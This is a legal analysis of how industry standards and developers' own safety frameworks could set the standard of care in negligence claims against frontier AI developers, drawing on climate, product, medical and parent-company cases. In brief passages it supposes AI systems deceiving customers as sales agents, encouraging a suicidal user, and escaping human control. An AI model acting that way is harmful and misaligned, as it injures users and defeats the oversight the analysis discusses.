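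Milieudefensie has meanwhile started a second case to make Shell stop drilling new oil and gas fields and cut its emissions step by step between 2030 and 2050. The groups are also encouraged by a French case. On 25 June 2026, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions its customers cause when they burn its oil and gas (Sarliève 2026, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*). That case gives only limited support to arguments about unwritten duties, because the claimants relied on a 2017 French statute that requires large companies to publish and carry out a vigilance plan.

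### AI providers' duties in China and Germany

In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court has already used industry practice to decide how careful an AI provider must be. The case concerned a chatbot that offered a user 100,000 yuan if its answer about a university campus was wrong. The newspaper City News Service calls it China's first judicial response to a tort claim over errors by generative AI. Reports date the judgment to December 2025 or January 2026. It is final because neither side appealed, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

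The user would have had an easier case under product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. But the court held that a generative AI service is not a "product", according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). (The EU's new product-liability directive does cover software.) The court therefore applied Article 1165 of the Civil Code, the general rule on fault, under which the user had to prove carelessness, harm and a causal connection between them. A summary by Thorpe on the website AcademicJobs lists three duties of a provider:

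1. It must block harmful content.
2. It must warn users of the system's limits.
3. It must use technical measures that improve accuracy, such as having the system look up documents before it answers.

On accuracy, the court found that the company had taken reasonable care because it used measures common among AI providers and told users that answers might be wrong, according to CTILS's case report *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The government's 2023 interim measures on generative AI already required providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy but didn't specify them, and the judges used industry practice to decide which steps were enough.

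By contrast, under the BGH's airbag ruling a German manufacturer cannot rely on what its industry usually does. The Hangzhou approach is reasonable for a wrong campus address, which a user can check in a minute. It would be a poor rule for dangerous capabilities, because if no developer used a certain safeguard, none of them would be careless for leaving it out. The court may not have meant its approach to apply to such cases. Gowling WLG describes the direction of Chinese rulings as "strict on illegal content and transparency, pragmatic on accuracy". The Hangzhou court did not need its findings on care to dismiss the claim, because the user had not proved any loss beyond the time spent checking. Even so, it published the case as a "typical" one, and other Chinese judges are likely to consult it.

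The same court was less lenient with a platform where users created and shared models that generated images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, the court held the platform liable for contributing to copyright infringement because it had not taken the necessary preventive measures, and an appeal court upheld the judgment. The images were clearly recognisable, so the platform could have foreseen the infringement far more easily than a chatbot company can foresee one wrong answer among millions.

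German courts have ruled against AI developers without setting out a comparable list. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court provisionally barred xAI from repeating a false statement by its chatbot Grok about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. In November 2025, a Munich court held OpenAI liable for reproducing song lyrics. Neither decision depended on an industry code or a safety framework, and no German or Dutch court appears to have used one yet to decide what care an AI developer owed.

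German law does not require proof of carelessness for an order to stop repeating a false statement, so the Hamburg court had little reason to ask what careful developers do. That question is more likely to arise in a claim for damages after an injury. A German user in the Hangzhou user's position would probably have lost before the court reached that question, because a user's time is not among the interests that section 823 protects.

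### The objection that judges are making policy

Judges are commonly accused of making policy when they decide climate cases, but not when they decide which skier should have given way. The lawyer Bergkamp (2026) argues in *Milieudefensie heeft ongelijk* that climate policy is a matter for the legislature, not the courts. He assisted Milieu & Mens, a foundation that joined the Shell case on the company's side and argued that only the state can weigh emissions against the affordability and security of energy. Shell made a similar argument.

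Germany's highest civil court, the BGH, largely accepted this reasoning on 23 March 2026, when it dismissed claims against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. Three directors of the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe had sought a ban on selling new petrol and diesel cars after October 2030. They argued that the carmakers were using up the remaining carbon budget and would thereby force the state to restrict the claimants' freedom later. The BGH held that no statute gives individual companies a carbon budget. It also considered a lawsuit between two parties unsuited to balancing the interests involved in setting one.

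The carmakers had obeyed an EU regulation on vehicle emissions, and the court held that the regulation settled the matter conclusively. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR) objects that the regulation sets only relative limits for each manufacturer's fleet and no absolute ceiling, so it cannot have been meant to rule out wider duties in civil law.

Elbert de Jong and Marvin Reiff, in Verfassungsblog's *The BMW and Mercedes Climate Cases* (2026), accept that courts have good reasons for restraint in disputes about how to share burdens across society, but argue that deciding the parties' rights and duties is a civil court's core task, even when the answer has political consequences or depends on science. They cite a Swiss case against the cement company Holcim, in which a court in Zug held that judges, not the legislature, are competent to rule on alleged violations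 of private law. The appeal court in the Shell case gave a further answer to the argument for restraint, finding that neither the EU nor the Netherlands had meant its climate legislation to be exhaustive, and that governments expect companies to do more than the legislation requires.

Legislatures can also overrule the courts. New Zealand, a common-law country, did so on 24 August 2026 with an act that Verfassungsblog (2026) describes as the first national law to comprehensively rule out civil liability for contributing to climate change. Court-made duties are easier to justify when a legislature can reverse them, though a reversal is of little help to a company that has already paid damages. A divided parliament may also leave a doubtful judgment in place for years.

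The objection is strongest when a court has to choose a number that will govern a company's future conduct towards everybody, as the claimants wanted in the Shell case. It is much weaker when someone has already been injured and the judge has to decide whether the defendant was careful. The judge cannot wait for legislation, because dismissing the claim also decides who bears the loss. A private AI standard is therefore more likely to influence a judgment on a past release than to support an order setting safety thresholds for future models.

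## Industry standards as evidence of negligence in common law

The clinic from the earlier example, whose computers a criminal broke into with the help of an AI model, might sue the model's developer for negligence in an American court. It would argue that the developer should have tested the model's hacking ability before release, and it would want the jury to hear what other developers do.

### How a custom reaches the jury

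Parties prove an unwritten practice to the jury through witnesses, usually an expert who knows the trade or people who work for other firms in it. The witnesses have to show that the practice concerns the same danger and that the firms following it are comparable with the defendant. American judges used to exclude many written safety codes as hearsay because the defendant could not cross-examine the drafters. Under the federal rules of evidence, an expert can now read passages from an authoritative publication to the jury, although the jurors do not receive the document itself. State courts have their own rules, which are often similar.

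Jurors decide how much an industry custom proves. Under section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of accident law, following the custom of others in like circumstances is evidence of care, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence. Neither is conclusive, and California's standard instruction on custom tells jurors to consider whether the custom itself is reasonable. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) makes a stronger claim, that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and customs as "strongly probative of negligence". That is probably accurate where the standard was meant to prevent the accident that happened, but a jury can still find that the firm was not negligent.

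Evidence of custom does not create a duty of care. Some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from claims by shooting victims, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect American states to differ in the same way over criminal misuse of AI.

### A shower door and two tugs

In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), New York's highest court held that evidence of a customary safety practice was enough for a jury to find a landlord negligent. The tenant, Vincent Trimarco, was getting out of the bathtub in 1976 when its glass door broke and cut him badly. The door looked like safety glass but was ordinary thin glass. An expert testified that shatterproof materials had been in common use for bathtub enclosures since the early 1950s, and one of the building's managers admitted that landlords had customarily chosen them for new or replacement doors since at least 1965.

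The court explained that when many firms take a precaution, this shows the jury that it is feasible and that the defendant had a chance to learn of it. The custom must be fairly well defined but need not be universal, and the defendant must have known of it or been careless not to know. The landlord still won a new trial because the trial judge had let jurors hear about a safety-glass statute that did not apply to a door this old. Lawyers who cite an AI standard can expect the same objection if the standard covers a different kind of model or took effect after the model's release.

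The claimants in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) won without proving that tugs customarily carried radios. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and several other tugs had taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeal court in New York, found that only one tug line routinely supplied its boats with radios. He still held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that receivers were cheap and fairly reliable and that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He added that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

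A developer therefore cannot defend itself merely by showing that nobody in the industry runs a particular test. But the ruling does not make every available precaution compulsory. Radios were cheap and their benefit was obvious, and both points are harder to show for a three-week evaluation of an AI model.

### The Hand formula and a skipped test

Hand later turned the comparison into algebra. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank after the man in charge of it had been away for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that an owner lacks due care if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L):

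B < P × L

Jurors seldom see the Hand formula. Under California's general instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The formula's factors still shape the lawyers' arguments. Fathom, an AI governance advocacy group, lists them as the likelihood of the harm, its severity and the burden of further precautions.

The numbers in this example are assumed. The clinic's developer skipped a test that would have cost $4 million, including the cost of a three-week delay. Without the test, there was a 2% chance that criminals would use the model for a wave of break-ins costing their victims $500 million. With the test, the developer would have found the danger and added safeguards that reduced the chance to 1%. P is that one-percentage-point reduction, so P × L is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million. The developer was careless because this is more than the $4 million cost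 of the test.

The loss has to include the harm to everyone the developer put at risk. If the jury counted only a $300,000 loss to the clinic, P × L would be $3,000, and hardly any test would be worth running.

A small change in the estimates can also reverse the result. If the safeguards would have cut the chance only to 1.5%, P × L falls to $2.5 million and the developer was careful. No expert can reliably tell 1% from 1.5% for an event that has never happened. The burden is disputable too. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, favours negligence over stricter forms of liability partly because a court can weigh benefits to the public that the developer is not paid for. A model that helps criminals find security flaws also helps companies repair them. If the delay would have cost those companies $2 million in the original example, B rises to $6 million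 and the developer was right to skip the test.

An industry standard can spare the jury from weighing the cost of a test against the probability and severity of the harm it would prevent, so the clinic's expert does not have to estimate that probability. If comparable developers all run the test, firms with money at stake have already concluded that it is worth its price, and the defendant can hardly call it impracticable.

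A jury has good reason to give more weight to a developer's failure to meet the industry's standard than to its compliance, although section 13 treats the two alike. Firms choose precautions mainly by what an accident would cost them, and when the victims are strangers, others bear much of the loss. An industry can therefore settle on too little care without any firm miscalculating.

### Deference in English courts

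In England, judges decide nearly all negligence cases without a jury, so lawyers argue more about how much weight a standard deserves than about whether it is admissible. Judges defer most to professionals.

The leading case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered serious fractures during electroconvulsive therapy in 1954. The hospital had given him no muscle relaxant and had not held him down, and doctors disagreed about whether either precaution was wise. The hospital won after the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if "a responsible body" of skilled practitioners accepts the practice as proper, even if other practitioners disagree.

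The House of Lords set a limit on this test in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy suffered brain damage when his breathing failed in hospital, and experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have inserted a breathing tube beforehand. The health authority won, but the judges held that a court must check whether the experts have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible view. They expected courts to reject the opinion of competent experts only rarely. The Privy Council had done so in a 1984 appeal from Hong Kong, when it found solicitors negligent for using a nearly universal way of completing property sales, because it allowed a dishonest solicitor on the other side to steal the money.

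Some American scholars, including Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi, have proposed a professional standard for AI developers modelled on the one for doctors. If courts also applied the *Bolam* test, a developer could win by calling a respected group of researchers who would also have released the model untested, even if most of their colleagues would not. The profession is also small and closely connected. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the independent organisations that test frontier models employ former staff of the leading developers and depend on those developers for access. A court would need to apply *Bolitho* rigorously and ask whether the experts had really weighed the danger to outsiders.

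Other English defendants can sometimes rely on an official code. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011), knitting workers in Nottinghamshire and Derbyshire said that factory noise had damaged their hearing. Their exposure was mostly between 85 and 90 decibels, and a 1972 government code set the limit at 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. The Court of Appeal held that employers should have protected workers exposed to less than 90 decibels from 1978, by which time a British Standard had made it possible to estimate the risk. By three votes to two, the Supreme Court disagreed and let the average employer rely on the code until the end of the 1980s.

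English law requires an employer with greater than average knowledge of a risk to take more than average precautions. Two larger companies were therefore liable from 1985, because they understood the risk better than other employers did. A frontier AI developer would find it hard to avoid this higher standard, since it usually knows more about its own model than any committee that writes an industry code.

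Lord Dyson, one of the majority, also said that a code would not help a defendant if interested parties had lobbied to lower its requirements, everyone in the field had become resigned to the danger, or the code had fallen behind the science. An AI code could fall behind within months, whereas the employers in *Baker* relied on theirs for well over a decade.

### Whether frontier AI has a custom

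In December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a comparison of developers' written commitments. They scored twelve frameworks from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each of 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four equally weighted parts. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may".

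One researcher scored three of the parts and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Anthropic's framework came first, but Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026.

| Part of the framework | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Score for matching the best framework on every criterion |
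|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Anthropic scored 34% overall and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, with Cohere last. These scores do not measure negligence, because the benchmark is deliberately demanding and comes from industries with decades of experience, whereas a jury would ask what a reasonable developer did at the time.

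For a lawyer trying to prove a custom, the developers' scores matter less than the practices they share. Nine developers monitor two to four kinds of risk, typically including cyberattacks, weapons that could kill large numbers of people, or models that escape human control. Ten scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model.

The agreement does not extend to details. Anthropic set the frequency of its tests by both time and training computation, and Naver promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, but seven developers scored 10% or less for specifying test frequency. Eight scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds. None set a numerical target for its safeguards, such as the share of attempts to trick the model that should fail. Only four scored 50% or more for a commitment to stop development if the safeguards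 proved inadequate. The clinic could probably show that developers consider it normal to test their most capable models for hacking ability, but not how thorough the test must be or which result should block a release.

As with a trade usage in contract law, the clinic would also have to prove that developers follow their written policies. The researchers scored only documents and warned that practice might be better or worse. They noted that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The clinic could use American pre-trial disclosure to obtain the defendant's test records and try to obtain those of other developers. A judge might well restrict access to competitors' records, leaving the clinic to depend on published test reports and former employees.

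Even without a custom, the clinic could cite the strongest framework, much as the claimants in *The T.J. Hooper* could point to the one tug line that supplied radios. G42 committed to yearly outside audits of its compliance, so a richer company would struggle to argue that it can't afford them. Companies outside the five leading developers earned the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The researchers caution that a company may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments when it is under less pressure to carry them out.

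Some frameworks also tie a developer's precautions to those of its competitors. In the version the researchers scored, Anthropic reserved the option to lower its safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little risk. Google DeepMind and Meta also measured risk in their frameworks against what other models could already do. If every developer matched its least careful competitor, the industry's custom would keep weakening, and under *The T.J. Hooper* a jury may reject such a custom.

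The argument behind these clauses has some force, though, because if criminals could have used a competitor's model just as easily, the skipped test would have prevented less harm. That makes P, the probability of harm in Hand's formula, smaller.

### Do voluntary standards already set the standard of care?

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already have legal force through American tort law. They cite the tug case to show that courts look for reasonable practice and not merely common practice. They conclude that documents such as the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, could carry weight even though no law requires companies to follow them.

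This is correct as a claim about evidence, but "legal force" is too strong, because a court that can demand more than the industry's custom can also disregard a voluntary standard. Kierans and colleagues use the example of a guide from NIST, a public agency, which is arguably more neutral than a company's own framework. They want NIST to improve the guide in six ways, for instance by requiring companies to document how they traded off risks against other aims. Until it does, jurors will find little in the guide about when a particular model was safe enough to release.

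Fathom worries that jurors without technical training may have to decide what was reasonable ten years earlier, when developers were choosing tests in a new and messy field. By then, it argues, companies may learn nothing useful about current practice from the verdict. It would prefer experts to keep the standard of care up to date.

Van der Merwe and colleagues see an advantage in the same process, because a court can judge each case on its facts while a regulator may struggle to keep its rules current. Ramakrishnan adds that jurors do not need to understand a model's inner workings. In car-safety cases they consider the manufacturer's policies, release decisions and accident record, and they can do the same for an AI developer. His argument is persuasive where a company ignored warnings or dropped a planned test. Fathom's worry is more serious when two careful teams would have chosen different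 tests. An industry standard with a clear date and scope would help the jury most in those cases.

### Ramakrishnan's proposals

Ramakrishnan would make it easier for some victims to win without proving an industry custom. He would let the jury infer that the developer was careless from an obvious malfunction alone, such as a model encouraging a suicidal user to kill himself. Courts already allow a similar inference when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence. A bolder version would require the developer to prove that it had taken care.

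He suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be a crime or a serious deliberate wrong if a person did it, or as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. The claimant would not need an expert, which matters because many experts have ties to the developers. The inference would probably not help the clinic, since a model that wrote hacking software for a criminal may have done what its user asked.

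Ramakrishnan's other proposal is a duty on developers to take care not to release models that do what would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it. Without such a duty, a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent may have no claim against the developer, even if the developer never tested the model for deception, because courts are slow to compensate purely financial loss.

He bases this partly on the industry's voluntary commitments to the American and other governments. Governments may have held back from regulating because of these commitments, so he thinks developers should not be able to deny the responsibility later. He concedes that this stretches the usual doctrine, because victims could rarely show that they themselves had relied on the commitments. New York's highest court made a comparable move in 2023, when it allowed fraud victims who had lost only money to sue an investment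 bank for failing to supervise the employee who defrauded them.

### The limits of tort law

Even if the standard were clear and the breach obvious, the clinic would still have to show that the breach caused its loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model.

If the model is known, the clinic must still show that the skipped test would have changed the outcome. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks claimants will often fail to show this because models are opaque, and favours strict liability, under which they would not have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often require less proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a patient died of a rare lung disease after doctors prescribed twice the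 maximum dose of a drug. The court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of harm, and that harm happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. This reasoning fits a skipped test less well than an overdose, because a test reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result.

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe other limits of tort law. They doubt that it can deter a disaster that would cost more than the developer is worth. It also deals badly with harm to society at large, such as election interference, and with small losses spread over many people. Cases take years and most settle, so courts produce few rulings that developers could learn from.

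Ramakrishnan illustrates that last problem with assumed figures. A developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety regimes to prevent a disaster that would cost $200 billion. The last two columns follow from his numbers.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected loss if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
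| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under Hand's formula, reasonable care requires the comprehensive regime, because it prevents $800 million of expected harm for an extra $150 million. A developer that always had to pay for a disaster could lose at most its $5 billion, so it would choose the basic regime, which costs it $60 million in total, over the advanced one, which costs $75 million.

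Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a better incentive, since it owes nothing if it takes reasonable care. His figures support this only for some standards of care. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer would choose it over the basic one, paying $50 million and facing no liability. If the court insisted on the comprehensive regime, the developer would do better to spend $10 million on the basic one and risk bankruptcy. The calculation leaves out its reputation and its managers' own stakes, which might change its choice. But an affordable industry standard that courts accepted could make such a company safer than an ideal one that it would ignore.

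Liability can also discourage the testing that any standard depends on. Test results may help claimants prove causation, and may show that a developer knew of a danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic and cite research on the nuclear industry, in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of good governance can significantly reduce liability. Both effects are plausible, since liability gives developers good reason to keep records when they expect reassuring results and a reason to avoid testing when they expect alarming ones.

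Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate harm or hire independent evaluators. He also suggests that if a developer wrongfully caused a catastrophe after omitting a specific precaution that might well have prevented it, and at least one comparable developer used that precaution, the company would face penalties and its directors could be personally liable. This would go further than the law on custom, because a claimant would need to find only one competitor that took the precaution. Ramakrishnan doubts that even this would be enough, and he wants independent bodies with the power to check developers' safety work before anyone is harmed.

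## When a company's own published rules count against it

A claimant can use a developer's own framework to argue that the developer took on a duty of care towards people it could otherwise have ignored. If a duty already exists, the framework may show how much care the developer should have taken. Courts keep these two arguments apart because a developer that owes the claimant no duty wins the case however badly it broke its own rules.

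### Claiming to be in charge

In the leading English case on creating a duty, 1,826 villagers alleged that the Nchanga copper mine in Zambia had repeatedly discharged toxic waste since 2005 into the rivers they used for drinking water and irrigation. They sued both the mine's owner, a Zambian company of doubtful solvency, and its British parent, Vedanta Resources, which employed 19 people and headed a group of 82,000 (Bradshaw, 2020, *Corporate Liability for Toxic Torts Abroad*).

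A parent company is not normally liable for the wrongs of its subsidiaries, so the villagers had to show that Vedanta itself owed them a duty of care. Much of their evidence came from Vedanta's own publications. In its report "Embedding Sustainability", the company had stressed that its board oversaw the subsidiaries. The law firm Freshfields notes in *Lungowe v Vedanta sustainability policies and the duty of care* that Vedanta had also claimed to set environmental standards for the whole group, train its subsidiaries to apply them, and monitor and enforce them.

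In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed. Lord Briggs treated a parent company's liability as an ordinary question of whether A owes a duty to C for harm done by B. The House of Lords had addressed that question in *Dorset Yacht v Home Office* (1970), holding that the government could be liable for damage done by young offenders who escaped while their guards were allegedly in bed. For a parent company, the answer depends on how far it took over, supervised or advised on the activity that caused the harm.

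Lord Briggs suggested that a parent may also be responsible if it "holds itself out" in published materials as supervising its subsidiaries, even if it does not supervise them. Its inaction may then be the "abdication of a responsibility which it has publicly undertaken". In *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (Cambridge University Press, 2019), Robert McCorquodale, who represented two campaign groups in the case, calls this passage crucial.

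A company's claim to be in control can be evidence that it was, much like an admission. It can also create a responsibility when the claim is false. The decision needed only the first point, since Lord Briggs thought the publications were enough on their own to make it arguable that Vedanta had intervened in running the mine. The second is harder to justify. Courts usually hold people to a responsibility they have assumed because someone relied on it, and the villagers had probably never seen a report written for investors. But a company that publicly says it has a danger under control gives regulators and others a reason not to step in.

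The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead in England, so an arguable claim was enough. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability, and no court decided whether it had owed the villagers a duty.

### The Shell pipelines

The Supreme Court returned to the question in *Okpabi v Shell* (2021). More than 40,000 people in the Niger Delta had sued Shell's British parent company over oil spills from pipelines that its Nigerian subsidiary operated. The Court of Appeal had dismissed the claim, and its majority appeared to accept that a parent could never acquire a duty merely by maintaining policies for the whole group. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021), the Supreme Court held that there is no such "reliable limiting principle". It also criticised the lower courts for weighing disputed evidence before Shell had disclosed its internal documents.

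The claimants' lawyers had sorted the reasoning in *Vedanta* into four routes to a duty, which Quadrant Chambers' *The Supreme Court revisits corporate responsibility for environmental damage* sets out:

1. The parent takes over the management of the activity or shares it with the subsidiary.
2. It gives defective safety advice or policies, which the subsidiary implements as a matter of course.
3. It issues safety policies for the whole group and takes active steps to have them implemented.
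4. It holds itself out as exercising a certain degree of supervision and control.

Lord Hamblen thought these were convenient headings, not separate legal tests. He found the case arguable on the basis of shared management and active enforcement. ESCR-Net's *Okpabi and others (Appellants) v. Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another (Respondents)* points out that the court repeated Lord Briggs's remark but did not rule on holding out. The English argument that would help an AI claimant most therefore rests on a remark that neither decision depended on.

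The trial is due to begin in May 2027. AllAfrica's *Shell Faces Trial Over Alleged Misleading Evidence in Nigeria Oil Spill Case* (2026) reports that the High Court will first examine whether Shell's witnesses misled the courts in the earlier proceedings. Shell had argued, partly on their evidence, that the Nigerian subsidiary was wholly autonomous. Even if the claimants win that point, they will have to show how the parent took part in running the pipelines or influenced how they were run through its policies, and that it did so carelessly (Wilde, *Extraterritorial liability of parent company for the torts of its subsidiary*, 2021).

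A Dutch appeal court has already ruled on the merits of a similar claim, brought by Nigerian farmers under Nigerian common law. Roorda and Leader, in *Okpabi v Shell and Four Nigerian Farmers v Shell*, describe it as the first European decision to find that a parent company owed a duty to foreign claimants. (Leader represented the *Okpabi* claimants.) The court found only a narrow duty, to ensure that one pipeline got a leak-detection system. It based this duty on the parent's active intervention in its subsidiary's affairs after 2011 rather than on anything the parent had published.

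### Customers, criminals and the "Catch 22"

The question about A, B and C is not limited to corporate groups, so it could also apply to an AI developer and its customers. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the English Court of Appeal let a Bangladeshi widow sue a British shipping company after her husband died dismantling one of its former ships in a yard the company did not own. If a criminal used an AI model to break into an English clinic's computers, the clinic could argue that the developer had publicly claimed to monitor its users and block hackers but had done neither.

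This would take the law further than any of these cases, because a subsidiary reports to its parent while a criminal hides from the developer. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can close an account in seconds, which is arguably more control than Vedanta's 19 employees had over a Zambian mine. The argument would be much weaker if the criminal had downloaded the model and run it privately.

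Companies have complained about this line of cases from the start. In a 2018 post on Oxford Law Blogs, the law firm Hogan Lovells recalled its warning of a "Catch 22", in which a parent company that adopted a human-rights policy, as the UN Guiding Principles recommend, might create a duty that people could then sue it for breaching. Bradshaw likewise fears that parent companies will supervise and publish less. Martyn Day, whose firm represented the Zambian villagers, took the opposite view in Miningmx's *UK court ruling on Vedanta a reminder to mining firms*. He wanted companies to treat their policies as commitments to act on rather than as a way to improve their reputation.

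Companies cannot always choose to publish nothing. McCorquodale notes that listed British companies have to report on environmental and human-rights matters, and some American states now require large AI developers to publish frameworks. A company can also avoid the false-claim problem by describing its practices accurately. Its lawyers may still find it easier to make the wording vaguer, which would tell the public less.

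### Voluntary undertakings in American law

American law generally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else, but a person who takes on a protective task may have to do it carefully. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after a Coast Guard lighthouse light failed. The US Supreme Court held that the government did not have to operate a lighthouse, but once it ran one and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out. French courts reasoned similarly about Total's inspection scheme in the *Erika* case.

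Two sections of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* set out the rule. Section 323 covers harm to the person for whom the defendant performed the service. Section 324A covers harm to others, so it is usually the one that a victim of AI misuse would need. The claimant must prove that:

1. the defendant undertook, for payment or for free, to perform a service for another person;
2. it should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect third parties or their property;
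3. it failed to take reasonable care in performing the service;
4. physical harm resulted; and
5. the failure increased the risk of harm, or the defendant had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the victim, or the harm happened because the other person or the victim relied on the undertaking.

Suppose a developer states in its framework that it monitors accounts for hacking and suspends offenders. It turns the monitoring off for a month to save computing power, and meanwhile a criminal uses the model to shut down a clinic's computers. A patient is injured because the staff cannot see her records.

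The developer will argue that it monitors its own product for its own purposes and performs no service for anyone. The California Supreme Court took a narrow view of such undertakings in *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), holding that Dow Chemical's research on silicones for an affiliated company did not give it a duty to women who later received silicone breast implants. The patient would have a better argument if the developer had sold the monitoring to the clinic or another customer as a safety feature. The *Restatement* leaves open whether a promise alone is enough if the defendant never begins to perform it. A developer that starts monitoring and then stops may therefore be in a worse position than one that never started.

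The patient would also have to show increased risk, which is difficult in California because of *Paz v. State of California* (2000). Property developers had agreed to install traffic signals at a junction, and a motorcyclist was injured there before they did. The court held that they had merely failed to reduce an existing danger. The AI developer would say that the patient was no worse off than if it had never promised to monitor anyone. She could reply that the junction was there before the property developers arrived, whereas this danger comes from the AI developer's own product. That is a good answer, but it supports a claim of ordinary negligence in releasing the model, which would not depend on the framework.

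Proving reliance is no easier for a patient who has never heard of the framework. The best claimant would be a patient harmed by an AI system that her own hospital used. If the hospital stopped checking the system's advice because the developer promised to watch for dangerous errors, the hospital's reliance is enough under section 324A. The developer may also have taken over a duty that the hospital owed her.

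The rule also covers only physical harm, so a clinic that lost money but suffered no injury or property damage would need another legal basis for its claim. The duty extends no further than the task the defendant took on, so a company that undertook to test its model every three months, as Naver did, would have no duty under this rule to test it every week.

A published claim of testing can also support a lawsuit for negligent misrepresentation. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped on a vinyl floor in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal of approval. The magazine had told readers it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good ones. A California appeal court let her sue the publisher because she had relied on the seal. A customer who chooses a model because its developer announced that it had passed a safety test is in a similar position if the test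 was careless and the customer is hurt.

### Can a company's rules set the standard of care?

Where a duty clearly exists, the claimant may still want to use the company's rules to show that it was careless. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in the garden area of an Indiana store. The jurors saw Wal-Mart's employee manual, and the judge told them that breaches of it tended to show "the degree of care recognized by Wal-Mart as ordinary care". They found for the customer, but the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the law measures care by what a reasonable person would do, and a company may set itself stricter rules than that. Jurors could consider the manual, but the judge should not have told them that it reflected Wal-Mart's view of ordinary care.

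New York is less favourable to claimants. In *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992), its highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself, and is not even evidence of negligence if the rule requires more than reasonable care. The court applied this test in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), where an operagoer with Parkinson's disease fell onto another member of the audience while returning to his seat in the dark. The opera house's rules required ushers to escort latecomers to their seats once the lights were down. The court held that this was more than reasonable care required, so breaking the rule could not support a claim.

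The New York approach is somewhat circular, because the judge must decide what reasonable care required before deciding whether the rule can help show it. That is manageable in a case about ushers, since a judge knows roughly what happens in a theatre. It is much harder in a case about testing a frontier AI model, where the developer's own rule may be among the best evidence available.

California has been more willing to admit such rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car on an emergency call, the state's Supreme Court held that safety rules can be evidence of what due care requires. An employer that adopts a rule has usually judged that it can follow the rule and still do its work, so the rule is evidence that the burden of the precaution, as the Hand formula uses the term, is bearable. The jury may still decide that the rule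 required more than the law does.

The main reason for caution is that firms should not be penalized for setting high standards. If breaking its own rule proved a company careless, companies could minimize their legal risk by having no rules. A developer that promised three weeks of outside testing and completed two could lose a case that a competitor would win by promising one day and completing it. Safety teams also need to be able to set targets that they sometimes miss.

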